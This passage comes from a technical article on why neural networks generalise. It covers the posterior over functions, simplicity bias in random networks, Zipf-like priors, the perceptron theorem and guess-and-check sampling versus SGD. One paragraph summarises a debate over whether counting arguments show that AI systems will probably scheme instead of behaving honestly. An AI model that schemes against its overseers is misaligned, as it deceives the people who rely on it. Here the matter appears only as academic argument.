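| 10 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^-18 | 3 × 10^-5 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^-86 | 4 × 10^-57 |

The zero-error function is by far the most probable single function, but a randomly drawn function is about twice as likely to make one error as none, because 100 different functions make exactly one error. From one error to two, the number of functions grows by a factor of 49.5 while the probability of each falls by a factor of 49, so the two levels are almost equally likely. After that, the number of functions grows more slowly, by a factor of 33 from two errors to three and 24 from three to four, and each level is less likely than the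 one before.

The model also shows that the mean error can remain substantial despite a very strong bias toward low-error functions. With r = 2, the zero-error function is about 10^15 times as probable as any single function with 50 errors, yet the mean error is 33%. With r = 9, the ratio is about 10^48, and the mean error is still 10%.

Inverting the model converts an error rate into a value of r. When Mingard and colleagues trained the digit network with Adam and cross-entropy loss, its mean error was 6.65% with 1,000 training images, 3.33% with 5,000, 2.20% with 10,000 and 0.89% with 20,000. If all images were equally hard, these errors would correspond to r values of about 14, 29, 44 and 111.

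### Most errors fall on a few images

The equal-difficulty model greatly overestimates how many functions are needed to cover 90% of the probability. With r = 49, the model requires every function with up to three errors and nearly half of those with four, about two million functions in all. In the main experiment, a few tens of functions were enough.

The reason is the handful of hard images mentioned earlier. Mingard and colleagues estimated the probability that a draw from the Gaussian process would misclassify each test image. These probabilities ranged over many orders of magnitude, down to about one in ten million or less for the easiest images.

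Their finding that errors on different images are nearly independent rests on one test. If errors were exactly independent, the probability of any function would be the product of 100 numbers, one for each image. Each number is the probability of an error if the function mislabels that image, or of a correct label if it doesn't. These products closely matched the frequencies they had measured directly, both for the Gaussian process and for SGD. The test covers only functions common enough to appear in the samples, so it does not establish independence for functions with dozens of errors.

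When errors are independent but not equally likely, the number of errors follows a Poisson-binomial distribution. Suppose the network gets each of ten hard images wrong 20% of the time and each of the other ninety wrong once in ten million times. The mean is still 2 errors in 100, but 226 functions now cover 90% of the probability, down from two million. The number would fall further if the ten hard images also had different error rates from one another.

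Unequal difficulty also explains why the most probable function in the main experiment makes one error, even though the average one-error function is less probable than the zero-error function. If errors are independent, the most probable function is wrong on exactly those images that the network gets wrong more than half the time, so this test set must have contained one such image. The other 99 one-error functions each get a different image wrong, mostly an easy one, and they bring the average down.

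On a second test set of 100 digits, Mingard and colleagues found that the zero-error function was considerably more probable than on the first, and the most common one-error function less so. The steepness of the curve and the position of its peak therefore depend partly on which images are in the test set.

### What the curve adds to the test error

A curve that falls by dozens of orders of magnitude is largely the same evidence as a test error of 2% in another form, although it looks much stronger.

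If errors on different images are independent, the straight line follows. Let p_i be the probability of an error on image i. Getting that image wrong instead of right multiplies a function's probability by the odds p_i/(1 − p_i). A function's log-probability is therefore that of the zero-error function plus the log-odds of every image it gets wrong. For k images picked at random, these log-odds add up on average to k times the mean log-odds over the test set. The average log-probability is therefore linear in k, however much the images differ in difficulty. Mingard and colleagues also regard this kind of independence as the most likely explanation of the line.

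Low error and independence together also guarantee that the high-error levels are extremely improbable. Mingard and colleagues cite a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often a sum of independent events can be far above its mean. If μ is the expected number of errors, then for any k above μ

P(k errors) ≤ exp(−k (ln(k/μ) − 1) − μ)

For the Gaussian process in the main experiment, μ was 1.61, so the bound on the probability of 50 errors is about 3 × 10^-54. Divided among 10^29 functions, that probability averages less than 3 × 10^-83 per function. This calculation uses the mean error and doesn't require the probability of any single function.

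Low mean error alone does not imply the shape of the curve, so the curve does contain some further information. A learner with a 96% chance of labelling every test image correctly and a 4% chance of guessing every label at random would also have a mean error of 2%. But it would give each 50-error function a probability of about 3 × 10^-32, more than 10^53 times as high as in the equal-difficulty model, and its curve would level off instead of continuing to fall. The posterior shows no such levelling off, so the low average error of random networks that fit the training data does not come from a mixture of perfect networks and useless ones.

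A steeper line does not always mean better generalisation, because the slope depends on more than the mean error. In the illustration with ten hard images, a typical extra error divides the probability by about two million, compared with 49 when all images are equally hard, although the mean error is the same. The slope depends mostly on how rarely the network gets easy images wrong, while most of the test error comes from the hard images.

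The calculation involves no optimiser, which is the most important fact about where the bias comes from. The low error and the steep fall both appear when one conditions random networks on the training data. An optimiser that does not favour any fitting function over others with similar amounts of weight space would get this bias from the architecture. It is still a conjecture that SGD shows the same steep fall at high error.

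### What small samples miss

The estimated probabilities of all the error levels should add up to 1, but for the digit network they added up to about 0.1. Mingard and colleagues consider this "not far off the correct value" and offer two explanations for the gap: expectation propagation is inaccurate, and a sample of 20 functions can easily miss the few that have most of the probability.

The illustration with ten hard images shows how serious the second problem can be. There are 4,950 functions with two errors, but only 45 of them have both errors on hard images, and those 45 hold nearly all of the level's probability of 0.30. A random sample of 20 includes one of the 45 about one time in six. The estimate for the whole level is close to zero if the sample includes none of them, and about 1.7, which is impossible for a probability, if it includes one. With three errors, only about 1.5% of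 samples include a function whose errors are all on hard images. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but a single sample usually gives an estimate that is much too low.

Despite this problem, the mean logarithm is fairly reliable, since no single function can change it very much. The estimated probability of each level is much less reliable, because it depends on the ordinary mean, which rare functions can dominate. There is therefore good evidence that the probability of a typical function falls exponentially, but the exact position and height of the peak are uncertain. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss the most probable functions, and check for them by sampling directly from the posterior. Those samples had a mean error of 1.61%, which supports a peak at low error without depending on this estimate.

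The choice of loss function is another caveat. The curve uses the version of the posterior that stands in for cross-entropy loss, but SGD matched the posterior most closely with squared loss. Mingard and colleagues also tried expectation propagation with squared loss, but preliminary tests showed substantial systematic errors. They estimate that the two versions of the posterior differ by less than a few orders of magnitude, which would matter a great deal when comparing two common functions but very little over a range of 80 orders of magnitude or more.

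### Randomised training labels

If networks generalise because of a strong bias in the posterior, weakening the bias should raise the error. Mingard and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the MNIST training labels with random ones. A network that fits every label must make exceptions for individual images, and those exceptions may affect how it labels similar images in the test set.

As they randomised more labels, the line became less steep. With 20% or 50% of the labels randomised, they judged that the bias was too weak to offset the greater number of high-error functions, so those functions would dominate the posterior. However, there is no sharp threshold. In the equal-difficulty model, any reduction in r raises the expected number of errors, and the network does no better than guessing only once r has fallen to 1.

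They also compared SGD with the Gaussian process directly, using squared loss, 20% randomised labels and a test set of 50 images.

| | SGD | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Mean test error | 13.4% | 5.80% |
| Share of probability on functions that both methods found | 24.3% | 99.3% |

Nearly every draw from the Gaussian process was a function that SGD also found, but about three-quarters of the SGD runs ended at functions missing from the Gaussian process sample. Limited sampling may explain some of that mismatch, because at an error of 13.4% a typical run gets six or seven of the 50 images wrong, and there are more than 100 million ways to do that. It cannot explain the difference in mean error, though, since one can measure an average accurately even if no function appears twice.

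Mingard and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement to the weaker bias, in line with their argument about volumes. But the comparison does not show that the posterior spread out. If a huge number of functions had dominated the squared-loss posterior, its draws would be very unlikely to have overlapped with the SGD runs 99.3% of the time. The claim that high-error functions dominate came from the cross-entropy version of the posterior. With squared loss, the posterior seems to have stayed fairly concentrated while SGD spread out.

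The result complicates the view that the optimiser is a source of good generalisation. Adagrad had about half the error of the Gaussian process with 1,000 clean training images, but SGD had more than twice the Gaussian process's error with 10,000 images and some random labels. The optimiser can evidently lower or raise the error substantially when the data leave the posterior less strongly biased. Differences in width may also contribute to both results.

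### Functions, weights or programs

These calculations multiply the number of functions by their probability. Counting alone gives the wrong answer, as Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. With 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, the number of functions that fit the examples has over 430 million digits. The share with more than 50% test accuracy was too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. If training were equally likely to find any of these functions, the network would almost certainly have failed on new sums, but it generalised. The same assumption also implies that wider networks, which can express more functions, should generalise worse, but they usually generalise better. Belrose and Pope blame the principle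 of indifference, which treats outcomes as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. They reject the principle in general, and use the example against the argument that AI systems will probably scheme because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour.

Several people who replied to the essay accept that networks generalise but think the essay counts the wrong things. They would instead count settings of the weights, or computer programs, because many more of these produce a simple function than a complicated one. A simple program needs only a few of the available bits, and the rest can take any value without changing what the program computes. Steven Byrnes argues that counting and favouring simplicity are therefore equivalent, and that neither predicts overfitting. Belrose doubts that programs are a good model, and "would be shocked" if the simplicity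 bias of networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. After choosing what to count, one must also decide how to sample it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one draws the chord. The prior P(f) avoids this ambiguity because it is defined by sampling weights from a specified distribution.

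## What untrained networks compute, and why simple functions often have low error

Among functions that fit the training data, the posterior's bias toward low error comes from the prior P(f). Researchers can measure this prior directly by repeatedly drawing random weights and recording which function each untrained network computes.

### Drawing random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues used the same design as the seven-input network described earlier, with two hidden layers of 40 units. Their network has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones describes its function completely. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can produce almost all of them.

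They drew the weights up to 10^10 times. If all functions had been equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice would have been about 10^-19. Instead, some functions came up again and again. When they ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the r-th most common one was close to

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

This is a version of Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in a text. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89, and the thousandth most common about 1 in 89,000. The formula has no adjustable constants. Drawing the weights from wider, narrower or differently shaped distributions hardly changed the curve.

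Extrapolating the formula to the rarest function implies that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can test only about the first ten. If the extrapolation is right, a typical random network does not compute an especially simple function. The 10^19 or so most common functions would share half the total probability, and the rest would be spread over functions too rare for anyone to expect to see the same one twice.

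### Kolmogorov complexity and its stand-ins

The functions that came up most often all had short descriptions. The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which here is the length of the shortest program that outputs the function's string. Changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant, but that constant can matter for short strings. More seriously, no algorithm can compute K(f) for every string, so experiments need a computable substitute.

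Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a file compression method. The algorithm scans the string and adds each new pattern to a dictionary as a "word". The complexity of a string of n bits is log₂ n times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. A string of identical bits has the minimum complexity, log₂ n, which is 7 for 128 bits.

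Entropy is a cruder measure that depends only on the share of ones. It is zero for a constant string and highest when half the bits are ones. The string 010101... therefore has maximum entropy, although "copy the last input bit" describes it fully. Lempel-Ziv complexity detects that repetition but misses other patterns. For example, it scores the digits of π as if they were random, even though a short program can generate them. Other measures include the number of operations in a compact logical formula for the function, and how often the output changes when one or two input bits flip. Probability fell with complexity on every measure that Valle Pérez and colleagues tried. However, the measures are sensitive to different regularities, and the researchers consider it an open question which measure best captures those in real data.

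### The coding-theorem bound

There is a general reason to expect that probable functions are simple. For many maps from inputs to outputs, including the parameter-function map,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the map but not on f. The idea behind the bound is that a probable function is easy to specify. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights could, in principle, work out the probability of every function and give the shortest codewords to the most probable ones. A function with probability P(f) then needs a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The codeword and a description of the architecture together make up a program for f, so K(f) can exceed log₂(1/P(f)) by no more than the length of that description. The description is short, because it only has to explain how to fill in the weights and run the network on each input.

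Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the rigorous proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, K, and only when it is large. They add that the version researchers fit to data, which replaces K with Lempel-Ziv complexity, works well, but nobody fully understands why.

The other limitation is that the bound can hold even if networks have no bias. It sets an upper limit on the probability of complex functions but does not determine how far below that limit any function lies. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, each would have probability 2^-128, and every function would satisfy the bound because no string of 128 bits needs a program much longer than 128 bits. The bound does imply that if a network is strongly biased, the functions it favours must be simple, but a separate argument is needed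 to show that the bias exists.

### An exact result for the perceptron

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues gave such an argument for the perceptron, a network with no hidden layers. It multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Their version adds no constant to the sum, so the all-zero input always gives 0. With n input bits, the number of inputs that give 1 can therefore be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. They proved that these 2^n counts are equally likely if each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, independently of its size and of the other signs.

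Take two inputs whose weights have sizes 1 and 2. The four combinations of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different count:

| Signs of the two weights | Inputs with output 1 | Count |
|---|---|---|
| −, − | none | 0 |
| +, − | 10 | 1 |
| −, + | 01, 11 | 2 |
| +, + | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |

The general proof also fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. Let J be the sum of the positive weights. The input that has ones exactly where the weights are positive gives the largest possible sum, J. Changing this input at any position lowers the sum by the size of the weight there, so an input gives 1 exactly when the sizes of the weights at the positions where it differs add up to less than J. Each of the 2^n inputs corresponds to a different set of positions, so the number of inputs that give 1 is the number of sets with a total size below J. Different sign patterns have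 different values of J (exact ties have probability zero), and so they have different counts. There are 2^n sign patterns and 2^n possible counts, so each count occurs exactly once.

For n = 7, the all-zero function therefore has probability 1/128. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, its probability would be 2^-128, smaller by a factor of about 10^36. Much of this gap exists because a perceptron can compute only a small fraction of those functions. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues estimate that a perceptron with n = 7 can compute about 400 million. The all-zero function is still about three million times as probable as the average function among these. Exactly seven of them output 1 for only one input, so those seven have an average probability of 1/896.

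Functions with very few or very many positive outputs are also simple in the sense of having short formulas, because a formula can just list the exceptions. With seven inputs, a function with at most four exceptions needs no more than 27 "and" and "or" operations. About 7% of random perceptrons compute such a function. A function drawn uniformly from all 2^128 possibilities has about a 6 × 10^-32 chance of being one.

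The theorem does not cover how probability is divided among functions with the same number of positive outputs, but simpler functions tend to be more probable there too. Among five-input perceptrons with 16 positive outputs, a function that copies one input bit is about three times as probable as the average if the weights come from a uniform distribution, and about ten times as probable if they come from a normal distribution.

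A strong preference for nearly constant functions is not obviously useful, since a constant function gets about half of the odd-or-even digits wrong. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that in very wide networks without added constants, extra ReLU layers never raise the average entropy and normally lower it. In very deep networks, the two constant functions have nearly all the probability. The preference for low entropy disappears in a perceptron without an added constant if the input bits are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Such a perceptron gives opposite outputs to opposite inputs, so exactly half of its outputs are positive. Adding hidden layers or a random constant restores the preference.

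Generalisation depends on whether networks favour simple functions among those with balanced outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this by training small networks on target functions that all had maximum entropy. The error still rose with the complexity of the target.

### Insensitivity to small changes

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, describe the favoured functions differently. They asked how many bits of an input one has to flip before a random network changes its label. For very wide ReLU networks with long inputs of n bits, the nearest input with a different label is on average at least

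√(n / (2π ln n))

flips away. If one flips bits at random instead of choosing the best ones, the number of flips needed grows in proportion to n, and in simulations it was about n/3. With 1,000 bits, that makes about 5 well-chosen flips or about 330 random ones. For a function drawn uniformly from all possible functions, the corresponding averages are 1 and 2.

Flipping one of the n input bits changes a wide network's output by only about 1/√n of the output's typical size. The effects of random flips partly cancel, so their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of flips, and reversing the output's sign takes on the order of n flips. Well-chosen flips all push the output in the same direction, so many fewer are enough.

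This result shows that Kolmogorov complexity does not quite describe what networks favour. The parity function, which outputs 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd, has a very short program. But flipping any input bit changes its output, and De Palma and colleagues conclude that its probability in a random network is exponentially small in n. Every function that is as insensitive to bit flips as a typical random network has low Kolmogorov complexity, but parity shows that the converse is false. This is consistent with the coding-theorem bound, which allows a simple function to be very rare.

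Insensitivity is also closer to what image classification requires, because two pictures that differ in a few pixels should usually get the same label. De Palma and colleagues found that in networks trained on MNIST, correctly classified digits were further than misclassified ones from the nearest input that the network labelled differently.

### Weakening the bias in the chaotic regime

None of this shows that the simplicity bias causes good generalisation. ReLU networks have nearly the same bias whatever the distribution of the weights, so some other property of the networks could be responsible. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias by changing the standard deviation of the weights, σ_w, in networks of tanh units, which map any number to one between −1 and 1. When σ_w is small, similar inputs stay similar as they pass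 through the layers. When σ_w is large, the network enters the chaotic regime, in which small differences grow from layer to layer and similar inputs can end up with unrelated labels.

One experiment sampled 10^8 random weight settings for a network with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units. At σ_w = 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, deep in the chaotic regime, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average function's probability is 3 × 10^-39, so any one of the simplest functions would appear only about once in 30 trillion draws.

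A factor of 10^25 is too small because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Suppose that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK). There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so their total probability is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

If α = 1, the two exponentials cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If α = 0.9, functions with 100 more bits of complexity are together about 1,000 times as probable as the simpler ones, and if α = 0.5, they are about 10^15 times as probable. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over complexity at σ_w = 1, but at σ_w = 8 almost all the probability was on complex functions.

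They then trained both networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. They used a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network has recently got wrong. On simple target functions, the network with σ_w = 8 made far more errors than the one with σ_w = 1, and it typically learned a function more complex than the target. On very complex targets, both did badly. For comparison, they picked functions uniformly at random from the 2^64 that fit the training data, and these functions did no better than chance.

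In another test, they discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a set limit. When they raised the limit above the target's complexity, the uniform learner's error grew in proportion. The error of the network with σ_w = 1 hardly changed, because it rarely learned the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

Changing σ_w also changes where training starts, so SGD might have done worse in the chaotic regime for reasons unrelated to the prior. Mingard, Rees and colleagues addressed this by predicting the results from the prior alone. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. Averaged over training sets, its posterior probability is therefore roughly proportional to

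P(f) (1 − ε)^m

They grouped functions by complexity and approximated the second factor from the five lowest-error functions in each group. The predicted distributions over complexity captured the main trends in the trained networks for both values of σ_w and for several targets and training-set sizes. This is good evidence that most of the damage came from the prior.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how high a target's prior probability must be for the network to learn it. Functions unrelated to the target are wrong on about half of all inputs, so each has a probability of about 2^-64, or 5 × 10^-20, of fitting 64 examples by luck. Because their combined prior is close to 1, together they outweigh a target whose prior is well below 5 × 10^-20, but not one whose prior is well above it. By the Zipf formula for the ReLU network, only about 2 × 10^17 of the 3.4 × 10^38 functions have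 priors above this threshold.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, stopping at the first perfect fit. The test error on these real images also increased as larger weights or extra layers pushed the networks further into the chaotic regime.

The preference for simple functions therefore depends on the design of the network. Teney and colleagues have since built on their *Neural Redshift* (2024). According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, this later work attributes the simplicity bias to ReLU units and considers ReLU networks nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. The tanh results complicate the attribution to ReLU units, because a tanh network with moderate weights had much the same bias as a ReLU network.

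### Complexity and error on MNIST

Lempel-Ziv complexity is awkward for images, which have no natural order for listing their labels. Researchers often use the critical sample ratio instead, which is the fraction of inputs in a sample that are critical. An input is critical if the network gives a different label to some other input that differs from it by no more than a small, fixed distance r in any coordinate. A high ratio means that the function's boundaries between labels pass close to many of the images.

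When Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the posterior, they calculated this ratio for the functions they had built by flipping some of the correct labels of 100 MNIST test images. Functions with more errors had higher ratios, meaning they were more complex, and the more complex functions had lower posterior probabilities.

Part of the correlation comes from how they built the functions. A digit usually resembles other digits of its own class, so flipping its label tends to create a boundary close to it. But this raises the complexity only because the correct labels have few such boundaries. If odd and even digits were mixed at random, flipping labels would not make the function more complex, so the correlation between complexity and error depends on the digits as much as on the network.

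The correlation between complexity and probability, by contrast, appears even without a learning task. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 250 random weight settings for a four-layer convolutional network and used each to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Labellings with lower critical sample ratios were more probable, although none of the labellings was related to what the images showed.

### Why the data have to be simple too

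According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learning algorithms have the same error on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible target function. Suppose the network with 128 possible inputs is trained on 64 of them. There are 2^64 target functions that agree with the training labels. For any unseen input, half of these functions give the label 1 and half give 0, so whatever the network predicts is wrong for half of them. Its average error on unseen inputs is therefore 50%, and the same is true of any other learner.

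A network that does better than chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on other targets. If the network learns a target perfectly, reversing that target's labels on all 64 unseen inputs produces such a target. The training data stay the same, so the network learns the same function and gets every unseen input wrong. On truly random targets, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the error of their trained networks was equal to or higher than that of a learner that picks uniformly among the functions that fit the training data.

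### Does Occam's razor justify the expectation of low error?

Many researchers fill this gap by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these researchers usually identify a preference among fitting functions, interpret it as a preference for simplicity, and then assume, rather than explain, that simple functions do well on new data.

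Classical learning theory supports a form of Occam's razor, but its guarantee applies to low-capacity classes of functions. A small class containing only complicated functions gets the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions. Some error bounds do apply to individual functions, but they are tight only if the prior favours functions that fit the data, which is again an assumption about the problem.

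They also object that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language that describes it. A function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. Counting parameters doesn't help, since the curves sin(αx) have only one parameter but can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of suitably chosen points.

The objection about language is less damaging for neural networks than for simplicity in general, because the architecture and the distribution of the weights determine P(f) and nobody has to choose an encoding. The main finding on MNIST can also be stated without mentioning simplicity: random networks that fit the training digits usually label the test digits correctly. Sterkenburg and colleagues do not dispute such results. They criticise the next step, which is to explain why the functions behind real data are the ones with high P(f).

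The data have to be simple in the particular way that the network favours. Parity, for example, is simple, but a random network almost never computes it. Whether real data are simple in the right way is an empirical question. The chaotic-regime experiments support only the conditional claim that a stronger simplicity bias lowers the error if the target is simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether real data suit the network's prior by estimating the fit probability P(S) on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, for the real labels and for partly randomised ones. P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude as they randomised more labels. The real labels of these images therefore suit the prior far better than random labels do, and this comparison doesn't depend on any measure of complexity.

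Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to explain such a match. The first is to assume that the whole world is simple, which they consider too strong a claim to base an explanation on. The second is to point to the people who collect and label data, since their choices may produce datasets with simple patterns. The third is to look for the structure of each kind of data separately. Batterman and Woodward do this for photographs, whose statistics follow power laws and have other regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. The third approach fits the evidence best, because every measurement of the match so far concerns a particular dataset. However, it provides no general principle, and it allows that a preference for simple functions may hurt performance on some tasks.

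Even where the match is good, low test error may be misleading. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems should be distrusted, because they probably rely on superficial features that happen to work in the training data. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them would do well on a test set from the same source as its training data, but fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. A bias toward low-error functions can therefore include a bias toward shortcuts of this kind.

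## Drawing random weights until the training data are fitted

Most of the posterior estimates described so far rely on an approximation, such as infinite width or a sampler that explores only part of the weight space. Guess and check avoids both by drawing random weights, without an optimiser, until a draw fits every training example. Because the draws are independent, the first network that fits is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior P_B(f|S) at the network's real width.

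### The cost of guessing

If one draw fits the training set S with probability P(S), finding a network that fits takes 1/P(S) draws on average. For comparison, a learner that guesses each label uniformly at random fits n two-class examples with probability 2^-n, so it needs about 65,000 attempts on average to fit 16 examples and about 4.3 billion to fit 32. With ten classes the probability is 10^-n, and fitting 16 examples takes 10^16 attempts on average.

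With only a few training examples, random networks can be less likely than coin flips to match all the labels. Peleg and Hein point out that random networks tend to give every image the same label, and a network that does this cannot fit a training set containing both classes. With more examples, random networks can be much more likely than coin flips to match all the labels, but the expected number of draws still grows with every example. Experiments with guess and check have therefore mostly used two classes and at most 32 training examples. For larger problems, researchers such as Madhow and Wang study random interpolators through proofs.

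### What the success rate reveals

The number of failed draws is informative in itself. Let S_n be the first n training examples. Every network that fits n + 1 examples also fits the first n, so

P(S_{n+1}) / P(S_n) = probability that a random network fitting the first n examples labels the next one correctly

Suppose one draw in 10,000 fits 16 examples, and one in 12,000 fits those 16 and a seventeenth. Then 10,000/12,000, or 83%, of the networks that fit the 16 also get the seventeenth right. Averaged over many choices of the seventeenth example, this ratio is the test accuracy of random interpolators. In principle, one could therefore count draws to measure how well they generalise, without using a test set.

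Multiplying the ratios together gives the fit probability for the whole training set:

P(S_n) = a_0 × a_1 × … × a_{n−1}

Here a_i is the probability that a random network that fits the first i examples labels the next one correctly. For the coin-tossing learner every a_i is 1/2, so each new example doubles the expected number of draws. If random networks that fit the examples so far are 83% accurate, the next example raises the expected number of draws by only about 20%. A network whose probability of fitting n examples falls much more slowly than 2^-n must therefore generalise better than chance.

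This explains how Peleg and Hein could extend one of their experiments, on the digits 0 and 7, to 128 training images. The coin-tossing learner would need about 3 × 10^38 attempts. Even a trillion draws would normally be enough only if the geometric mean of the factors were at least 81%. The experiment's success is therefore evidence that random interpolators label most new images of these digits correctly. The link between the ratio and the test accuracy is only approximate for their data, because Peleg and Hein kept the two classes balanced in each training set.

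### Training without gradients

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) used guess and check to challenge the view that networks generalise because of a bias in SGD, and proposed the volume hypothesis instead. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis as predicting that networks still generalise when guess and check replaces gradient descent.

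Chiang and colleagues used a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to tell apart two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 after seeing 2 to 32 training examples. Some settings of the weights fitted the training set but misclassified 10,000 test examples. Yet the networks found by guessing did much better on test images than linear models, and about as well as SGD-trained networks with similar training loss.

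For larger training sets and more classes, they used two methods that improve a network step by step without calculating gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time. Random greedy search tries random weights near the best ones found so far. Networks trained with either method generalised about as well as those trained with SGD.

Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these larger experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis. Both searches move from one setting of the weights to a better one nearby, as SGD does, so all three could share a bias unrelated to volume. Guess and check is the only method that samples interpolators in proportion to the volume they occupy.

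They concluded that the implicit bias is "generic", meaning that it does not depend strongly on the optimiser. On this view, networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, and any bias specific to SGD is secondary.

### Comparing networks with similar loss

The match between SGD and guess and check depends on comparing networks with similar training loss. Chiang and colleagues noticed that, even among networks that fitted every training label, those with lower training loss tended to have better test accuracy. They therefore sorted the networks into bins by training loss and compared the two methods within each bin. According to the slides for their talk, SGD would do "much much better" without the bins, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

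The raw loss is useless for this purpose because, once a ReLU network labels every training image correctly, multiplying its weights by a large enough number brings the cross-entropy loss as close to zero as one likes without changing any label. Chiang and colleagues removed this effect by dividing the network's output by the norm of each layer's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares).

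Comparing networks within bins of similar normalised loss removes the effect of SGD's tendency to find interpolators with unusually low loss, which may be the implicit bias in question. The volume hypothesis concerns typical interpolators, most of which have a higher loss than the networks that SGD finds. The bins are still reasonable if networks with the same normalised loss generalise equally well however one finds them. In that case, SGD contributes only a low loss, and any other method that reached the same loss would work as well.

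### Large starting weights stop SGD early

Peleg and Hein found another problem, in the starting weights. They trained 2,000 LeNets with SGD on the same 16 MNIST images, eight zeros and eight sevens, and found 2,000 more by guess and check. They compared the two groups' average accuracy on all 2,008 test images of the two digits, without sorting the networks by loss.

SGD scored 83.6% and guess and check 82.8% when the starting weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original study. SGD scored 96.3% with a standard initialisation. The scale of the weights made no difference to guess and check, because it depends only on the labels. Peleg and Hein found the same pattern with 4 and 32 images, with the digits 3 and 5, and with two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

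The near tie under the original initialisation is hard to reconcile with the remark on the slides that SGD would do much better without the bins. The two groups may have run SGD with different settings.

The standard method, called Kaiming initialisation, gives smaller weights to units with more inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. Under the usual Kaiming rule, the weights of a unit with m inputs have a variance of 2/m, whereas weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 have a variance of 1/3. Units in the five layers of the full-sized LeNet have 25, 150, 256, 120 and 84 inputs, so the uniform weights are much larger. The differences in scale multiply across the layers, making the outputs roughly 1,000 times larger than under Kaiming initialisation.

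Large outputs are a problem for SGD because of the shape of the cross-entropy loss. Let m now stand for the lead of the correct class, meaning its output minus the output of the wrong class. With two classes, the loss on one image is

ln(1 + e^(−m))

and its slope with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m). An image on the wrong side of the boundary has a slope of between 1/2 and 1, so SGD has a strong reason to correct it. For a correctly labelled image, the slope is about 0.27 at a lead of 1 and only 2 × 10^-9 at a lead of 20. When outputs are very large, an image that has only just crossed to the right side may already have a lead of 20 or more. The gradient then almost vanishes, and SGD stops with the boundary still close to the training images. Peleg and Hein confirmed this by tracking the size of the gradient during training. Shrinking the range of the starting weights to between −0.2 and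 0.2 was enough to fix the problem.

The original comparison was therefore between random networks and SGD networks that had barely started to improve on their first fit. But early stopping does not explain the whole difference. Peleg and Hein also tested networks after a single epoch of SGD from a Kaiming initialisation, when their normalised losses were similar to those of the guessed networks. The SGD networks were still more accurate, both overall and within each bin. This is the most direct evidence against the argument that SGD contributes only a low loss.

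Mingard and colleagues found a close match between SGD and the posterior. Early stopping is less of a concern for this result, because in some of their experiments the match improved when they trained past the first perfect fit.

### Width

Chiang and colleagues reported that randomly drawn networks that fit the training data generalise better as they get wider, which would help to explain why large models work so well. They compared networks within the same loss bin and found that wider ones had higher test accuracy. Peleg and Hein reproduced this trend, then reversed it by changing how they normalised the loss.

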